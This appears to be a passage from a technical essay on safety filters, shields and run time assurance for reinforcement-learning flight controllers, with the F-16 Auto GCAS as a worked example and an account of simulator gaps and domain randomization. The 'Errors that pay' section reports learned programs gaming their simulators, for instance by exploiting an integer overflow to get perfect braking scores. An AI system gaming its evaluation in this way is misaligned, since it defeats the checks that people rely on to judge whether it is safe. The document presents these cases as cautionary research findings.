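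The team made five flights with fixed worst-case limits and five with learned limits. Averaged over small squares of the canyon floor, 24.99 per cent of the policy's commands passed with the fixed limits and 63.1 per cent with the learned limits. The learner skipped its update whenever the backup controller took over, so with the learned limits it could also learn from more than twice as large a share of each flight.

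This is good evidence that the fixed limits were much wider than that canyon required. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the figures are for how often the software approved a command, and a more permissive check will always approve more. The learned limits covered three standard deviations either side of the predicted average. If the disturbances were independent and normally distributed, about one in 370 would fall outside those limits, or one every seven seconds at 50 decisions a second. A single small excess may do no harm, but the guarantee does not cover it. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say the method does not handle an abrupt push by a person. It also relied on a simplified linear model and on a laboratory motion-capture system that gave the drone's exact position, which a fighter will not have. The task was modest too, since the policy learned by imitating the backup controller.

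Another way to loosen a shield is to let it accept a small probability of failure. A strict shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to a bad state, which in an uncertain environment may be most actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a toolkit that lets the user set the acceptable risk. For each action in each state, it computes the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It masks actions for which this probability exceeds the user's threshold. If all of them exceed it, the toolkit offers the least risky one. TempestPy works with environments that use the Gymnasium interface, so researchers can add a shield to an existing training program with a few lines of code if they have a model to compute it from.

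Pranger and Könighofer tested it in two small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping in the direction of the tile's slope. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent away from the edge. The shielded agent earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times, while an unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal but kept falling in throughout training. In the second, the agent had to avoid a patrolling adversary. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed that the adversary would always make the move that was worst for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoided capture, but the unshielded agent never learned to do so reliably.

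The few falls into the lava are to be expected with a threshold above zero. The risk calculation assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the action, but the agent can take another risk at the next step. If it takes a separate 1 per cent risk at each of 100 steps, every action passes a threshold of 0.01, but the agent still has a 63 per cent chance of failing. Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold, but this guarantee applies to each action rather than to the whole episode.

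Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield that permits some risk of a crash must either let through some policies that exceed the limit or interfere with some that meet it. For example, an aircraft might be equally likely to end up in either of two situations, each with a fatal action and a harmless one, and the designers might accept a 50 per cent chance of a crash. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one situation meets that limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. The shield's decision can depend only on what has happened so far, not on what the policy would have done in the other situation. If the shield allows the fatal action in both situations, it lets the second policy through, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a policy that met the limit. With a limit of zero the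 conflict disappears, because checking each action is then enough.

Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep the safety guarantee and become less strict as they process records of what agents have done. These shields were significantly less restrictive than other safe shields in the researchers' experiments, but they can need large numbers of records.

Removing a few more actions by hand from a shield that seems too loose can make it less safe. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) defines the set of all state-action pairs that lead into the viability kernel, which is what an ideal mask allows, and notes that not every subset of it is safe. In the dive, suppose an engineer removed the hardest pull to protect the airframe but kept the 287-metre boundary. An aircraft at 290 metres would then have no action that saves it. Designers therefore have to recompute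 the whole set whenever they change the available actions.

### Exploring high above the ground

A rough set may be enough if nobody can compute the exact one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes "bounded exploration", in which designers let the agent act freely within a region where they know even the worst action is recoverable or does only limited harm. Its example is a quadcopter flying high enough that a human or another policy has time to rescue it. Konatala and colleagues followed the same reasoning when they let their agent learn to control a business jet several thousand feet up.

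How high the floor must be depends on the worst thing the agent can do before the rescue starts. Suppose the rotors can lift twice the quadcopter's weight and the rescue begins after two seconds. If the agent switches the motors off, the quadcopter falls 20 metres in that time and needs another 20 to stop. If the agent turns it upside down and applies full power, it drops 59 metres and needs another 176 to stop, 235 in all, even if it could turn upright instantly. Air resistance would reduce both totals, but a 40-metre floor based only on motor failure would still be too low for the second case.

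*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggests a less restrictive rule for designers who have a model and a trusted policy. The agent can take any action from which the trusted policy could still recover, so it may dive at the ground as long as that policy would have time to pull out. This requires the same dive calculation as before, but with the trusted policy's pull-out instead of the best possible one. The result still depends on the model.

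A high altitude floor needs much less modelling than a full shield, and it suits early training, when the agent's commands are close to random. But the finished policy will not have been trained to fly near the ground, and the aircraft can still overload its wing or collide with another aircraft at any altitude. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* similarly argues that hard-coded safety rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

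## Run time assurance: correcting the action after it is chosen

Unlike a shield, run time assurance (RTA) lets the agent choose any command. A separate program on board then checks the command before the aircraft carries it out, and replaces or adjusts it if a trusted policy could not recover from it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the agent's command the desired input and the command that reaches the aircraft the actual input. The filter needs only the aircraft's state and the desired input, so it works the same way for a pilot, a neural network or conventional software. Engineers can keep a verified filter when they retrain the agent, and a larger network does not make the filter harder to verify. Like a shield's, the guarantee still depends on the model being right. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that RTA still requires some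 confidence in the controller whose commands it filters.

### Switching to a backup controller

A switching filter, or *simplex* filter, consists of a monitor, a simple, verified backup controller, and a switch. The agent flies until the monitor finds that the aircraft is about to leave the safe set. The switch then gives the backup full control.

In the dive example, the aircraft descends at 150 metres per second and can pull up with a net upward acceleration of 39.2 m/s², so it needs 287 metres to recover. The monitor can calculate

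h = z − v² / (2a)

where z is the altitude, v is the descent rate and a is the strongest upward acceleration. The result, h, is the height that would remain after the hardest possible pull-up. While h is positive, the filter changes nothing, even if the agent is steepening the dive. When h reaches zero, the backup pulls at the full 39.2 m/s².

This assumes that the monitor checks continuously. If it checks only every half second, the backup has to take over at or above 362 metres to allow for the delay.

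The filter also needs a rule for returning control. An unlatched filter returns it as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make the controls switch rapidly at the edge of the safe set and wear out the actuators. A latched filter keeps the backup active until a separate condition is met, such as a clear flight path or a human's approval.

### Making the smallest correction

An optimization filter changes the agent's command only as much as safety requires. Researchers call it an active set invariance filter (ASIF). Dunlap and colleagues used one on the quadrotors that imitated spacecraft. At every decision, it solves this problem, a quadratic program:

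minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all u in U
subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here x is the aircraft's state, u_des is the agent's command, and U is the set of commands the aircraft can carry out. The filter sends the solution, u. The double bars denote the distance between u and u_des, so the first line selects the permitted command closest to the agent's.

The second line is the barrier constraint, and h is the *control barrier function*, which is zero or positive in the safe set. L_f h is the rate at which h would change with no control input, and L_g h is how much each unit of command adds to that rate. L_f h plus L_g h times the command is the total rate of change of h. The strengthening function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so the constraint lets h fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it is zero.

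For the dive, u is the net upward acceleration. The height falls at v metres per second, which gives L_f h = −v, and pulling up reduces the descent rate, which gives L_g h = v/a. With α(h) = 0.5h, the constraint becomes

−v + (v/a) · u + 0.5h ≥ 0, or u ≥ a · (1 − 0.5h/v)

Suppose that the agent commands zero net acceleration, which holds the descent rate at 150 metres per second. The two filters respond as follows:

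| Altitude | h | Switching filter | Optimization filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 587 m | 300 m | No change | No change |
| 387 m | 100 m | No change | Pulls up at 26.1 m/s² |
| 287 m | 0 m | Pulls up at 39.2 m/s² | Pulls up at 39.2 m/s² |

Each row of the table assumes that the aircraft is still descending at 150 metres per second. If the optimization filter has been working since 587 metres, the descent has slowed to about 136 metres per second by 387 metres, and the filter commands only about 17.5 m/s². The commanded acceleration peaks at about 28.5 m/s² over the whole recovery, so the early correction avoids the hardest pull.

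The drawback is that the filter intervenes sooner. If the agent were accelerating downward at 9.8 m/s², corrections would start at 662 metres. Designers can delay them by choosing a larger strengthening function. With α(h) = 2h, corrections to an agent holding a constant descent rate would start at 362 metres, but they would then grow more abruptly.

A filter can enforce several constraints at once, but only if there is always a command that satisfies all of them. Dunlap and colleagues combined six constraints for a spacecraft. One used stopping distance in the same way as the dive formula. By itself, it would have allowed the spacecraft to approach at about 2.5 metres per second from 50 metres away, but a separate speed constraint allowed only about 0.3 metres per second.

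### Formulas and forecasts

The formula for h describes an *explicit* safe set, because engineers work out its boundary in advance and the filter only has to evaluate the formula. Engineers cannot reduce the 13 equations of the F-16 model and a map of mountains to such a short formula.

An *implicit* safe set avoids the formula. The filter takes the current state, simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over, and checks the result. If p(t; x) is the predicted state after t seconds of backup control from state x, the safe set is

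{ x : p(t; x) is admissible for all t from 0 to T, and p(T; x) is in C_b }

The last condition is needed because a forecast covers only a limited time, and without the condition, a forecast that ended just before a crash would pass. C_b is a small set that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely, such as a level circle above the highest terrain.

Both designs can use either kind of set. Forecasting is easier to adapt to new terrain or a changed aircraft because engineers update the simulation instead of recalculating the boundary. But it takes more computing in flight, and errors can grow as the forecast gets longer. The software also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so it can miss a brief violation between them.

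### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a switching filter with an implicit safe set, and US Air Force F-16s have carried it since late 2014. The pilot is the primary controller. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map, and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, with lift five times the aircraft's weight, as in the dive example. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

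Hobbs and colleagues list the developers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that got in their way. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably be enough to make pilots switch it off. Pilots can therefore interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

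To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from this that an activation would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. At 150 metres per second, the aircraft travels 225 metres in that time, so in the dive example the system could act at up to about 512 metres without annoying the pilot.

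Because of the same priorities, Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The last exclusion exists because a faulty navigation unit could make the software roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An engineer using Auto GCAS to back up a learned policy would have to check how often the policy flew in these conditions.

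In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An account in Fighter Sweep, apparently of the same event, puts the start of the automatic recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, with the nose 55 degrees below the horizon two seconds earlier. At that angle the aircraft would have been descending at about 275 metres per second, and the dive formula gives a height loss of about 965 metres, or nearly 3,200 feet. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so the recovery was not entirely automatic.

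Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page has a date, so the smaller count may be older. The system was still in service in March 2026, when the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* showed a technician at Holloman Air Force Base repairing its components.

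For comparison, DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004 the Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents in which a working aircraft flew into the ground, with 24 deaths. That is about 2.6 accidents a year. The saves are strong evidence that a switching filter can work in a real fighter, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that crashed anyway. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from this kind of accident, but does not explain the figure.

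### Why an agent can come to depend on its filter

An agent that trains behind a filter may never learn to manage without it, whereas a pilot learns to fly before relying on Auto GCAS. Suppose an agent in the dive keeps commanding "hold" at 287 metres, and the filter pulls the aircraft up so that the flight continues. If the training data record "hold" as the action that led to this outcome, holding at 287 metres looks safe, and the frozen policy then flies into the ground if the filter is off.

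Hamilton and colleagues used an ablation study to test how often this happens, adding, removing or swapping parts of a system to find out what each contributes. They had tried to reproduce earlier results in safe reinforcement learning from the original code and found unfair comparisons. In some, the safe agents started from easier states or were the only ones with tuned settings. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the researchers corrected for this.

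Their own study used simulations of an inverted pendulum and of a spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, so its results may not carry over to aircraft. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to get within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

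They compared five ways of training:

- with no filter and no penalty
- with no filter, but a penalty for breaking a limit
- with a filter and no penalty
- with a filter and a penalty whenever it intervened
- with a filter, recording its command in the training data instead of the agent's

They used PPO and SAC, and tried all four kinds of filter on the docking tasks but only an implicit switching filter on the pendulum. This came to 88 combinations. For each, they trained ten agents from different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training), 880 in all. They then froze each policy and tested it 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

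These results are for PPO agents trained with a filter and a penalty for interventions. "Steps over the limit" is the average number of one-second steps per run in which the spacecraft broke a speed limit with the filter off. A run lasted at most 1,000 steps.

| Task and filter in training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over the limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit switching | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
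| 2D, implicit switching | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 2D, explicit optimization | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| 2D, implicit optimization | 95% | 77% | 156 |
| 3D, explicit switching | 94% | 93% | 1.0 |
| 3D, implicit switching | 89% | 92% | 1.2 |
| 3D, explicit optimization | 89% | 89% | 6.0 |
| 3D, implicit optimization | 3% | 0% | 78 |

Only the agents trained with the explicit switching filter flew safely without it in both tasks. With the filter off, the 2D agents trained with the explicit optimization filter still docked in 80 per cent of runs, but they broke the speed limit for about 153 steps. Most of their dependence on the filter would not have been visible from the success rate alone. In the last row, the filter intervened at every step, so the agents hardly learned the task.

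Hamilton and colleagues suggest that agents learn more from a switching filter because it acts only at the last moment and leaves them free to explore. Another possible reason is the size of the penalties. The agent lost 0.001 points for each step of intervention but at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. In 2D, agents that trained with the explicit switching filter but no penalty averaged −22.5 points in tests with the filter on, with 242 interventions per run. Only the speed penalty could produce such a low score under the published reward, so the spacecraft must often have been over the limit even with the filter working.

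With penalties, relying on that filter would therefore have lowered the score substantially. The penalised agents with the explicit optimization filter triggered 199 interventions per run and still averaged +1.8 points, so relying on it lowered their score by only about 0.2. The switching filter's advantage may thus come partly from letting the spacecraft break the limit, which a safety device should not do. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger intervention penalties for future work.

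The results on reward design are clearer. In the 2D task, PPO agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty spent 126 to 144 steps over the limit. Agents trained with only a filter spent 115 to 155 steps over it once the filter was off. Agents trained with only a penalty spent about one step over it, but they had broken the limits freely during training. If training itself has to be safe, the study recommends combining a filter with a penalty for needing it.

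Recording the filter's command as if the agent had chosen it worked badly with PPO. It breaks PPO's assumption that the actions in its data came from its own policy. In the 2D task with the explicit switching filter, none of the agents trained this way docked, and with the filter off they were over the limit for nearly all of a run, which lasted 18 steps on average. The pendulum agents trained this way kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the filter, but for an average of only 65 without it.

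Two of the study's comparisons need more caution. The 2D agents trained with a penalty and no filter had the same set-up in all four filter comparisons, yet their success rates with the filter off ranged from 68 to 93 per cent. Differences of that size can therefore arise by chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 1 and 150 steps over the limit. Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that filters help PPO more than SAC, but no group of SAC agents docked in more than about 11 per cent of runs, and the designers had chosen the reward values with PPO in mind.

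For their later quadrotor flights, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues trained the policies without the filter's constraints and added the filter after training. A second filter kept the quadrotors away from each other and from the laboratory walls.

A policy's dependence on the filter matters less if the filter is always on in flight. With the filter on, the 2D agents trained with explicit optimization docked slightly more often than those trained with explicit switching, and took about 510 steps compared with about 710. But a filter such as Auto GCAS turns itself off when a subsystem fails, which leaves a policy that depends on it without protection.

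### Learning when to switch

A filter that takes over too often makes the agent useless. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) tried to learn when to switch controllers. At each step, their agent only chooses whether an untrusted controller or a safe one flies the aircraft.

They begin with faults in two common rules. The first rule lets the untrusted controller continue if its predicted flight stays safe for a fixed time. This rule can act too late, as can a safe set that guarantees only one more safe step. A longer forecast still misses an unavoidable crash that lies beyond its end.

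The second rule switches when the aircraft is about to leave the states from which the safe controller can recover. This is safe, but it can switch unnecessarily. In the dive example, if the safe controller pulls up at only 29.4 m/s², the filter takes over at 383 metres, even if the untrusted controller would have pulled up in time at 39.2 m/s².

Miller and colleagues reward the agent for each step flown by the untrusted controller and add a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. They prove that a penalty of

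r_max / (γⁿ · (1 − γ))

is large enough, where r_max is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of states. If the best achievable score is zero or more, the policy that achieves it never enters an unsafe state. With γ at 0.995 and 10,000 states, however, the penalty would be about 10²⁴ points. The researchers used the maximum number of steps in an episode for n instead, and with 400 steps the penalty is about 1,485.

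The proof covers the best possible policy, and PPO does not necessarily find that policy. In practice, Miller and colleagues tested the networks after each round of training and chose the best performer among those that had stayed safe. They then compared it with a filter that calculates every state the untrusted controller could reach, over 100 randomised runs per scenario. The table gives the percentage of time for which each method let the untrusted controller fly:

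| Scenario | Learned switch | Reachability filter |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3 | 19.5 |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 56.6 | 7.4 |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5 | 77.9 |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0 | 48.1 |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8 | 53.8 |

Neither method had a safety violation in these runs, which puts the failure rate below about 3 per cent per scenario at 95 per cent confidence. In the aircraft scenario, the learned switch took about 4 milliseconds per decision, while the reachability filter took 193. An agent that issues 50 commands a second has only 20 milliseconds for each.

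In a separate test, the reachability filter let the car break the safety limit in one car-following case. Miller and colleagues write that they used the exact set of recoverable states for that scenario, which should have prevented a violation if the car started inside the set. They do not explain the discrepancy.

A larger problem is that the learned switch for the aircraft is a neural network with about 645,000 parameters. The argument for run time assurance is that engineers can trust a complicated controller because a simple, verified program checks it. If that program is a large network, they have to verify the network or rely on test runs, as with the original controller.

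### Learning the recovery manoeuvre

*An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the filter's fixed recovery manoeuvre with a learned one. The agent commands the aileron and elevator of the Hürjet, a Turkish Aerospace jet trainer. Unlike a fixed roll and pull, which takes no account of where the terrain is lowest, a learned manoeuvre might turn towards a valley.

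The agent observes the aircraft's motion and a 16-by-16 grid of distances to the ground ahead, which software calculates from a terrain map. It also observes three measurements of the ground below. A single forward distance had not been enough, because it showed the obstacle but not the ways around it. A convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, compresses the grid before SAC uses it.

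The agent loses 250 points for hitting the terrain or for excessive negative g, and a perfect flight earns at most 250. It gets credit for level flight only when the software detects no collision within the next ten seconds. Training runs start 750 to 2,000 metres from an impact, with pitch and roll angles between 0 and −90 degrees. As described, these starts include banks to one side only and no inverted flight.

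Sevgili and colleagues say the method significantly improves on conventional collision avoidance. They support this with the judgement of experts at their company and graphs of one simulated recovery. They report neither a collision rate nor a direct comparison with a conventional system, so the claim remains untested.

They also describe no rule for taking control from the pilot, so they trained a backup controller without a monitor. Engineers most need to trust the backup in a switching filter, because nothing corrects it. One way to use a learned recovery safely would be to forecast its path before each step, keep the plain 5 g pull in reserve, and allow the learned manoeuvre only while the plain pull could still clear the terrain.

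## What the simulator leaves out

Sevgili and colleagues tested their learned recovery only in simulation. Whether it would save a real jet trainer depends on how closely the simulator matches the aircraft, and no simulator matches exactly. Engineers call this difference the *simulator gap*, or sim-to-real gap. It can arise because the flight model responds differently from the aircraft, the agent receives better information than real sensors provide, or real opponents don't behave like simulated ones. The program may also contain errors that raise the agent's score.

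### Wrong dynamics

Part of the gap between the simulator and the real aircraft comes from measurement. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a network to move the control surfaces and throttle of a small drone as it followed another aircraft by camera. They built the flight model by estimating the drone's aerodynamics from three test flights. One of the most important numbers in the model, how quickly lift grows with angle of attack, more than doubled when they changed the instrument used to determine that angle. It was 1.34 from the first flight, when they relied on the flight computer's estimate of the angle, and 3.11 and 2.85 from the second and third, when they measured it with a wind vane.

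The equations can be wrong too. In axes fixed to the ground, an aircraft's acceleration is force divided by mass. In axes that turn with the aircraft, the velocity components also change because the axes themselves rotate, so the equation has an extra term:

ground axes: dv/dt = F/m
aircraft axes: dv/dt = F/m − ω × v

where ω is the aircraft's rate of rotation. Van Hamersveld and colleagues had mixed the two, so the extra term worked against the simulated drone whenever it turned. At 25 metres per second, turning at 0.4 radians (23 degrees) per second takes a sideways acceleration of 25 × 0.4 = 10 m/s². In the faulty program it took about 20.

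They found the mistake only after the policy had flown successfully, and they take the flights as a sign of its robustness. That is fair, but they were lucky that the simulated drone was harder to turn than the real one. If it had been easier to turn, the policy would have learned to rely on turns that the real drone could not make. The flights also did not reveal the error, so a successful flight is weak evidence that the simulator is correct.

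Timing matters as much as aerodynamics. The same policy trained with 40 to 50 updates per second, but the onboard software supplied only 10 to 20 in early flights. At 25 metres per second, the drone moves half a metre between updates at 50 per second and 2.5 metres at 10 per second. Van Hamersveld and colleagues describe matching the training and onboard rates as one of their key insights.

How much the simulator has to get right depends on the action set. In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a quadrotor flew upside down through a moving gate. Its policy commanded total thrust and rotation rates 100 times a second, and an onboard controller worked out the motor speeds. Han and colleagues chose these commands because direct motor commands tend to widen the gap between simulation and real flight, while position or velocity commands make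 the aircraft less agile. Thrust and rotation-rate commands probably leave a smaller gap than motor commands because the onboard controller can correct for a motor that is weaker than the simulated one.

### Information the aircraft will not have

Search estimates that the agent on the X-62A may have received fewer than 100 numbers from the opposing aircraft, while real sensors can produce megabits per second that software must first turn into an observation. Sensor data can also be wrong or incomplete. Radar warning receivers report threats that are not there, radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and infrared cameras lose aircraft against a low-contrast sky. Without GPS, an aircraft may have to rely on inertial navigation, which can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At a steady 0.8, the error is about 250 metres after ten minutes.

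The US Air Force's VENOM programme, which uses operationally configured F-16s as test aircraft, plans to build the agent's observations from sensor data. An agent trained on exact positions would then have to act on inputs unlike those in its training.

Designers can simulate sensor errors, but they have to know which errors to include. Van Hamersveld and colleagues at first added independent errors to each camera frame, and the tracking software easily averaged them out. They then made the errors persist for about a second, delayed the detections and grouped missed frames into longer gaps. In their model, the chance of detecting the target in a frame fell from about 73 per cent at 50 metres to 40 per cent at 150 metres.

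The simulator did not include false detections. In one flight, the camera software and the operators both mistook a bird or another aircraft for the target, and the policy followed it as normal. The policy's training had given it no way to distinguish a false detection from the real target.

Another problem came from an input that gave the policy the time since the start of the engagement. This number stayed small in training because every episode had a time limit. In flight, the controller ran continuously while a pilot switched its authority over the aircraft on and off, so the clock kept counting. If training episodes had lasted at most 30 seconds, for example, and a pilot gave the controller authority after ten minutes, the network would have received a value 20 times the largest it had trained on. The drone's behaviour became unpredictable in flight, so the researchers removed the input,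 which had not been useful anyway.

Engineers could have caught this problem on the ground by running the flight software for as long as a real sortie and comparing each input's range with its range in training. A more accurate flight model would not have prevented it.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues also had the real drone chase virtual targets, to find out whether the control or the camera caused failed flights. Software calculated where an imaginary aircraft would appear in the camera image and passed that position to the policy. The drone, the wind and the control surfaces were real, but the detections were simulated and free of error. This is useful for testing one part of the gap between simulation and real flight at a time, but a success against a virtual target is not evidence about the camera.

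### Opponents that behave differently

Simulated opponents do only what someone programmed them to do or what they learned in the same simulator. *Search* notes that the X-62A had not faced non-cooperative adversaries, which would not share their position.

In the drone study's training simulator, the target was a point that moved steadily or accelerated, at up to 12 metres per second along each axis. In later simulated tests, the policy did better than two conventional steering methods under almost all conditions. But against a target that flew in a straight line at 20 metres per second, partly outside the training range, it succeeded in 70.2 per cent of runs, while a simple rule that kept the nose pointed at the target succeeded in 91.8 per cent.

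Engineers can measure an engine's thrust or a camera's error rate and correct the simulator, but they can't do the same with an enemy because the enemy may change tactics after being observed.

### Errors that pay

A flaw in a simulator can be worse than an inaccuracy, because a learning method keeps any behaviour that scores well, even if it works only because of the flaw. The classic aviation example is in Robert Feldt's *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), which describes a system for stopping aircraft on a runway. The aircraft catches a cable, and a computer sets the brake pressure on two drums each time another 10 metres of cable have run out. The control program had to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It also had to keep the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 g and avoid overloading the cable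 or the aircraft's hook.

Feldt used genetic programming rather than reinforcement learning. Genetic programming is a form of evolutionary search that scores a population of programs in a simulator and makes new ones by combining and altering the best. Each run had 1,000 programs and lasted 200 generations. The programs did not learn from individual steps as a reinforcement learning agent does, but both methods select for a high score, whether it comes from a good solution or a faulty calculation. The same kind of error can therefore lead both to bad solutions.

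*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes a 1997 case in which some programs braked a landing aircraft so hard that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero. (A 16-bit whole number, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, and adding one more gives zero.) The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave these programs perfect scores, even though the force would have been disastrous in a real landing.

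Feldt's papers from the time do not mention the overflow. The 1998 paper reports on 80 evolved programs, and *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) reports on 400. Both used a version of the simulator converted from C to Java. Each of the 80 programs failed between 392 and 3,609 of its 10,000 test cases, so they do not appear to have found a way to score perfectly. They may have come from a corrected simulator. The evidence for the overflow is therefore a believable account published about two decades later, which gives no numbers to check. Both papers describe a runway, though some retellings put the system on an aircraft carrier.

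The 1998 paper warns that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because every program is evaluated in it, making it a "single point of failure". The 1999 paper contains an example of this risk. None of the 400 programs overloaded the cable, and Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper one might be enough. But the simulator left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the oscillation caused by the tape stretching. Both could affect the peak load, so an engineer would need to measure it on real equipment before changing the cable.

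Other cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* involve shortcuts common in flight simulators. Karl Sims evolved virtual swimming creatures in a simulator that added up motion in small time steps, which was accurate for normal movement but accumulated errors in fast movement. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which turned those errors into speed. In a later project, the simulator used longer time steps for simulated robots made of fewer cells. Robots evolved with very few cells and sank into the ground between steps. The program pushed them back out, and the push propelled them.

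In both cases, the researchers fixed the flaw and got more realistic results, but that doesn't always work. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the best solution placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, and the next search produced a solution that broke a different physical law.

The sign of a simulator error can determine whether an agent benefits from it. The extra term in the drone simulator made turning harder, so the agent gained nothing from it. With the opposite sign, the term would have turned the flight path with the nose, and the agent could have learned to turn without any sideways force. The agent would have scored well in training, but the drone would have skidded straight on when it tried to turn in real flight.

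### Varying the simulator

The usual defence against an inaccurate flight model is *domain randomization*. Before each episode, the program draws new values for uncertain quantities such as thrust or motor delay, usually from a range around the measured value. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ R(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn at random for each episode

where ξ stands for all the varied quantities, R is the total reward and E is the average. If the agent does not observe ξ, it has to find one policy that works reasonably well across the whole range.

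That caution reduces performance. A drone flying at 10 metres per second needs 2.5 metres to stop if it can brake at 20 m/s². If its braking might be 30 per cent weaker, it needs up to 3.6 metres. A policy that has to stop in time in every case must therefore start braking 3.6 metres before the stopping point, even on a drone that could stop in 2.5.

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured this trade-off on two racing quadcopters, a 3-inch and a 5-inch model. The course was a figure of eight with seven gates, each 1.5 metres square. The networks commanded the four motors directly and trained with PPO for 100 million steps. They earned roughly one point per metre of progress towards the next gate, lost a small amount for rotating fast, and lost 10 points for a collision.

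For each drone, the researchers trained policies with four levels of randomization. At 10 per cent, for example, they multiplied each parameter by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1. They flew each policy three times, for 12 seconds each time, and repeated each flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions. The rewards in this table are averages over the three flights.

| Drone | Randomization | Reward in simulator | Reward in flight | Gates passed in flight |
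|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch | 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 37, 37, 37 |
| 3-inch | 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 36, 35, 35 |
| 3-inch | 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 39, 39, 38 |
| 3-inch | 0% | 80.9 | 8.1 | 5, 5, 7 |
| 5-inch | 30% | 74.1 | 62.9 | 42, 42, 41 |
| 5-inch | 20% | 89.6 | 71.3 | 48, 49, 48 |
| 5-inch | 10% | 95.4 | 72.2 | 46, 47, 46 |
| 5-inch | 0% | 99.3 | 13.0 | 8, 13, 8 |

Both drones earned more reward in real flight as randomization in training fell from 30 to 10 per cent. With no randomization, they passed a few gates and then missed. The policies trained without randomization scored highest in the simulator, so an engineer choosing by simulated reward would have picked the only ones that failed in real flight.

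Simulated crash rates were a slightly better warning because they put the policies in a more useful order. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the policies trained without randomization crashed in 0.6 per cent of episodes on the 3-inch drone and 2.0 per cent on the 5-inch, compared with 0.0 and 0.1 per cent for those trained with the most randomization. But a crash rate of 0.6 per cent gave little reason to expect that all three real flights would fail.

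The best amount of randomization also depends on how success is measured. On the 5-inch drone, the policy with 10 per cent randomization earned slightly more reward than the one with 20 per cent but passed fewer gates. The 10 per cent policy flew faster, at about 8.7 metres per second compared with 8.1, so it must have taken a longer path. Ferede and colleagues conclude that their reward did not quite match the aim of flying the course quickly.

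The results do not establish the best level of randomization. The study tested no levels between zero and 10 per cent, and three flights of the same network show how repeatable that network is, but not how much a network from a second training run would differ. A motion-capture system gave the drones their position, so these flights tested the dynamics but very little of the sensing.

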